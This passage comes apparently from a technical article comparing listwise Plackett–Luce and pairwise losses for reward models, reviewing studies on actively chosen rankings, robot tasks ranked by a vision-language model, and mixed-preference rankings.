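When rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, the listwise loss should need slightly fewer rankings than full breaking to reach the same precision. When they don't, either loss can come closer to the right rewards. Few experiments show which loss trains a better network. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2025)*, a survey, presents the two simply as alternative ways to learn from rankings. The InstructGPT team compared two ways of batching pairs, without publishing figures, and reports no test of the listwise loss. The early Starling reward models used the listwise loss, which shows that it can train a working reward model but not whether pairs would have done as well.

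Three recent studies trained a reward both with a pairwise loss on all pairs from each ranking and with a listwise loss on the whole ranking. The pairwise loss did better in one study, the listwise loss did better in another, and the third showed no clear difference. Most of the gaps have plausible causes other than the loss.

### When an algorithm chooses what to rank

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, consider a developer who collects rankings in rounds. In each round a prompt arrives, an algorithm picks up to K of the N available responses, and a labeller ranks them according to the Plackett–Luce model. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The developer aims to learn to pick a good response to each prompt. The suboptimality gap is the average amount by which the picked response's true reward falls below that of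 the best response.

Their algorithm, M-AUPO, selects responses whose rewards are still uncertain. When it learns from pairs, it gives a candidate set S the score

(1/|S|) × Σ_(i<j) p_ij (1 − p_ij) v_ij

where |S| is the number of responses in the set, p_ij is the estimated probability that i beats j, and v_ij measures the remaining uncertainty about r_i − r_j. The algorithm starts with the highest-scoring pair and adds responses one at a time, as long as the score does not fall.

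This step takes more computation with the listwise loss, because the responses that remain at each stage depend on the ranking, which the labeller has not given yet. The score is therefore an average over all possible rankings, of which there are 120 for five responses and more than 3.6 million for ten. Lee and colleagues approximate the average with five simulated rankings. Full breaking doesn't need an average, because it compares every pair in the set whatever the ranking.

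This explains why Lee and colleagues found rank breaking faster. With sets of up to ten responses, 200 rounds took 1.31 seconds with pairs and 6.89 seconds with the listwise loss. The parameter updates themselves take more computation with pairs, because the method makes a separate update for each pair. By the researchers' count, update time grows with K³ for pairs and K² for the listwise loss. A developer who already has the rankings doesn't have to choose responses, so wouldn't get the speed advantage.

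The accuracy results come from simulated data with five features, 100 prompts and 100 responses per prompt. The table gives the gap after 200 rounds, averaged over 20 runs, for three methods of choosing responses. The first two could choose up to five per round, and the last always chose two.

| How the algorithm chose responses | Gap, listwise loss | Gap, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 |
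| At random | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| The best response so far and a random one | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The two losses are identical for two responses, so the difference of 0.01 in the last row must come from chance, rounding or some detail of the implementation. The difference with random sets of five is no larger. Pairs have a clear lead only with M-AUPO, where the two versions also chose different responses. Lee and colleagues attribute that lead to errors in the simulated average.

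The random sets come closest to isolating the effect of the loss, but the number of updates still differs. A ranking of five gives ten updates with pairs and four informative updates with the listwise loss. At equal rewards and K = 5, the efficiency formula gives full breaking an efficiency of 0.92, so the listwise loss should have an error about 4% smaller. The experiment is too coarse to detect that difference, because identical losses can give results that differ by 0.01.

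Lee and colleagues also prove that longer rankings help. If every set has K responses, the main term in their bound on the gap is proportional to

d / √(KT)

where T is the number of rounds. The term is the same for both losses. Earlier bounds, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, had grown with K, as if longer rankings did harm. The new rate agrees with the equal-reward calculation, in which the information in a long ranking grows in proportion to K.

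The bound has a further term, which is smaller for pairs by a factor of K⁴. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that pairs may be more stable, and as a theoretical explanation for why splitting rankings works in practice. This is weak evidence, because the bound is too loose to explain a difference between 0.04 and 0.02. With the simulation's five features and 200 rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the term is about 50 even for pairs, while the true gap could not exceed 2.

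The experiments on real text used only the pairwise loss. They used 5,000 prompts from each of two datasets, one with 100 candidate answers per question and the other with seven. The language model Gemma-2B computed 2,048 features per answer, and a separate reward model supplied the labels. The gap shrank as K rose from 2 to 7, so longer rankings helped full breaking here too, but the experiments didn't test whether the listwise loss would have gained more.

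### Images ranked by a vision-language model

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, ranked three, four or five camera images at a time by how close the arm was to completing the task in each. A small image network learned the reward from these rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the arm to maximise it.

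After a warm-up phase, each run had 182 rounds. In each round, the arm attempted the task once and the vision-language model ranked four new groups of images, giving about 728 rankings per run. Katkuri and colleagues used five random seeds per setting and measured success over 20 attempts at the end of each run. The table shows the average success rate with its standard error, and the p-value from a paired test across seeds.

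| Task | K | Listwise loss | All pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 3 | 74 ± 10.7% | 83 ± 3.4% | 0.436 |
| Drawer | 4 | 86 ± 3.7% | 84 ± 9.1% | 0.883 |
| Drawer | 5 | 81 ± 10.2% | 89 ± 7.1% | 0.607 |
| Door | 3 | 40 ± 16.4% | 44 ± 18.7% | 0.836 |
| Door | 4 | 48 ± 19.3% | 52 ± 16.0% | 0.839 |
| Door | 5 | 54 ± 13.2% | 47 ± 22.0% | 0.830 |
| Button | 3 | 22 ± 5.6% | 36 ± 13.2% | 0.307 |
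| Button | 4 | 41 ± 18.4% | 45 ± 8.2% | 0.845 |
| Button | 5 | 26 ± 6.2% | 7 ± 4.4% | 0.045 |

Pairs had the higher average in six of the nine settings. Across all nine, the success rate was 54% with pairs and 52% with the listwise loss. Katkuri and colleagues cautiously interpret the last row as evidence that keeping the whole ranking can help. But if the losses were equally good, nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time. After their correction for multiple tests, the row's p-value is 0.405.

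The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the losses are equivalent either. For the door task with K = 5, the per-seed results give a 95% confidence interval of −78 to +92 percentage points for the listwise advantage. When Katkuri and colleagues reduced the feedback on the drawer task to one ranking of three images per round, the listwise loss averaged 49% and the pairwise loss 55%. On one seed the listwise run reached 85% and the pairwise run 0%, while on another they reached 15% and 100%.

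Both versions had the same network settings, number of rankings and random sampling of images, so this comparison is better matched than the one with M-AUPO. But they did not learn from the same rankings, because once the two rewards differed, the arms behaved differently, which changed the later images and rankings. A small early difference, whether from the loss or from chance, could grow over 182 rounds.

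The way pairs were stored may also have affected the results. The published algorithm stores each pair as a separate item, while the listwise version stores whole rankings. The reward network trained for up to 25 epochs in batches of 40, with 20% of the preference data held out to decide when to stop. If the batches and held-out data consisted of individual pairs, then with K = 5 the pairwise version made ten times as many updates per epoch as the listwise version. In that case, pairs from one ranking could also have appeared in both the training and held-out data, which could let overfitting go unnoticed. This is one possible reason for the 7% in the last row, since the same method had reached 45% with shorter rankings.

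Katkuri and colleagues also asked the vision-language model to compare two images at a time, with the same number of queries. The success rates were 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks, about as good as with rankings. When the items have equal rewards, a ranking of five carries as much information under full breaking as five independent pairs. If five times the information made no visible difference, labeller noise probably did not limit these policies, and a loss that handles noise slightly better could have helped little.

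### Rankings from several points of view

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest advantage for whole rankings in *MoPLEx*, but on a harder problem. They assume the rankings come from several groups with different preferences. Their method fits a separate Plackett–Luce model for each group and estimates which group produced each ranking.

For one test they used UltraFeedback, a dataset that orders four responses to each prompt by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each criterion served as a group. They trained on 3,612 rankings and tested on 452, using Qwen-3-0.6B, a small language model. They scored responses as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The score of a response y to a prompt x is

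r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the probability under the trained model, π_ref is the probability under the original one, and β is a constant.

Li and colleagues then replaced the Plackett–Luce models with Bradley–Terry models of the extracted pairs. Each test ranking contains six pairs, and the table shows how many of them each version ordered correctly, with standard deviations over three seeds.

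| Criterion | Plackett–Luce | Broken pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 79.4 ± 3.9% | 75.7 ± 2.1% |
| Honesty | 73.0 ± 1.3% | 71.3 ± 3.7% |
| Instruction-following | 76.9 ± 2.6% | 70.4 ± 2.3% |
| Truthfulness | 70.5 ± 1.3% | 69.2 ± 2.3% |
| Average | 75.0 ± 2.9% | 71.6 ± 2.7% |

The listwise version did better on every criterion. The average difference was 3.4 points, but with only three seeds, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +10, if the runs were independent.

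The gap is also too large for the efficiency calculation to explain. When the rewards are equal, training on pairs should be like discarding about 220 of the 3,612 rankings, which would be unlikely to lower accuracy by 3.4 points.

A more likely explanation is that breaking a ranking destroys evidence about which group it came from. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two populations. In one, half the people rank A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D and half rank B ≻ A ≻ D ≻ C. In the other, half rank A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C and half rank B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ D. Both populations have the same win rate for every pair and the same frequency for every ranking of three items, so we need rankings of all four to tell whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. No amount of data on separate pairs can recover the groups in this example, whereas full breaking loses only some precision when there is a single reward.

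How much this hurt the version with broken pairs depends on whether all the pairs from one ranking had to belong to the same group. If they did, the pairs together still carried some of the evidence. Three existing methods that fit mixtures of Bradley–Terry models assigned only about 27% of the rankings to the right group, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four groups. MoPLEx assigned 71% correctly.

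MoPLEx also lengthens the rankings by generating extra responses and placing them, in no particular order, below the four original ones. Li and colleagues tried totals of up to 32 responses. With 32, each original response beats 28 generated ones, which adds 112 artificial comparisons to the six real ones. If the pairwise version gave all comparisons equal weight, the artificial ones would have dominated its training. The listwise loss still has only four stages, one for each original response.

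The same experiments come close to a test with a single reward. A single Plackett–Luce model reached 65.5 ± 1.8%, compared with 58.2 ± 1.5% for ordinary DPO, which learns from pairs. But the Plackett–Luce model also used the generated responses, which on their own added about four points to the full method.

Others have trained language models directly on rankings, without a reward model. *Beyond Pairwise (2025)* introduces a framework for learning from top-k rankings and from choices among several responses, with DPO as a special case, and applies it to three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Such experiments are only indirect evidence about reward modelling, because they test the trained language model's own responses, not how well a reward scores responses from other sources.

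The small simulation by Zhu and colleagues is still the best available test in which the loss is nearly the only difference, and it favoured the listwise loss.

### Nearly certain preferences

Some preferences are so strong that one response almost always wins. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that small errors in these preferences can change a model's other predictions drastically. The reason is that odds multiply under the Bradley–Terry model:

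p_ij / (1 − p_ij) = p_ik / (1 − p_ik) × p_kj / (1 − p_kj)

In their example, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time, which implies that i beats j 67% of the time. Suppose that two training runs both learn the 2% correctly, but one puts the probability that i beats k at 99.99% and the other at 98.01%. The first run then predicts that i beats j 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the first run, but their formula gives 0.995.)

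Training does little to prevent such errors, because the Bradley–Terry loss is nearly flat where the model assigns a high probability to the correct order. The expected loss on the comparison of i with k is 0.056 at the correct probability and 0.059 at 98.01%. At 99.99% it is still only 0.092, although the difference in reward has doubled from 4.6 to 9.2.

A direct comparison of i with j would reveal the mistake. If the model predicts 99.5% and the true rate is 67%, the expected loss on that pair is about 1.1 higher than if the model predicted 67%. Full breaking includes this comparison whenever a labeller ranks all three responses together, so the risk of this mistake is greatest for responses that nobody has compared, such as the new ones a reward model scores during reinforcement learning.

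Katkuri and colleagues cite Xu and Kankanhalli's proof that the Plackett–Luce model is less sensitive than the Bradley–Terry model. That proof concerns the probability of a whole ranking of K responses. With either loss, the trained network gives each response one reward, and its pairwise predictions follow the rule above. The proof therefore doesn't establish that training with the listwise loss makes a reward model more robust. To test that, a developer could train several networks with each loss on nearly deterministic rankings and measure how much their predictions vary.

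### Limits of the theory for neural networks

The efficiency figures apply when there are many more rankings than parameters, so that labeller noise is the only source of error left. A neural reward model usually has far more parameters than training rankings, with each response appearing in only one ranking. Much of its error comes from predicting rewards for responses that were not in the training data, and would remain even if the labels had no noise. For rankings of nine equally good responses, full breaking raises the noise variance by 14%. If labeller noise accounts for a quarter of the squared error, this increases the total squared error by less than 4% and the typical error by less than 2%.

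The theory also assumes fixed features, but in a network the loss helps determine which features develop. The two losses weight early and late choices differently, so when the network can't represent the true reward exactly, they can lead to different approximations of it, however much data there is.

Many rankings now come from AI judges or from sorting numerical scores, and these need not contain anything like Gumbel noise. Sorting fixed scores always gives the same ranking, so no finite rewards minimise either loss, the fitted rewards depend on when training stops, and efficiency has no clear meaning. Forcing a complete order adds a different kind of error. Katkuri and colleagues told their vision-language model to rank every image even when the differences were subtle, so some of the order was probably arbitrary.

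Each loss needs its own tuning, because using the same learning rate for both doesn't make a comparison fair. For nine responses with equal rewards, the gradient of the summed pairwise loss with respect to the rewards is about 3.1 times as long as that of the summed listwise loss. If the developer averages over the 36 pairs instead, the pairwise gradient is less than a tenth as long as the listwise one. An optimiser such as Adam removes most of a constant difference in scale, but it doesn't correct for a different number of updates.

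Which loss performs better can also depend on the measure. Accuracy over all pairs counts a mistake between the two worst responses as heavily as one between the two best. The suboptimality gap used by Lee and colleagues depends only on the response the algorithm picks, and the robot's success rate depends partly on how well reinforcement learning works. A loss that improves one of these measures could leave another unchanged or make it worse.

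A cleaner experiment would train the same network with each loss on one fixed set of rankings, with all the pairs from a prompt in the same update and the same number of prompts per batch. A third version, with pairs weighted by 1/m, would show whether any advantage of the listwise loss comes merely from how it weights the stages. The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. If results varied between seeds as much as in the UltraFeedback test, it would take about 63 runs per loss to estimate the difference in accuracy with a standard error of half a point. Using the same seeds and data order for both losses might reduce that number.
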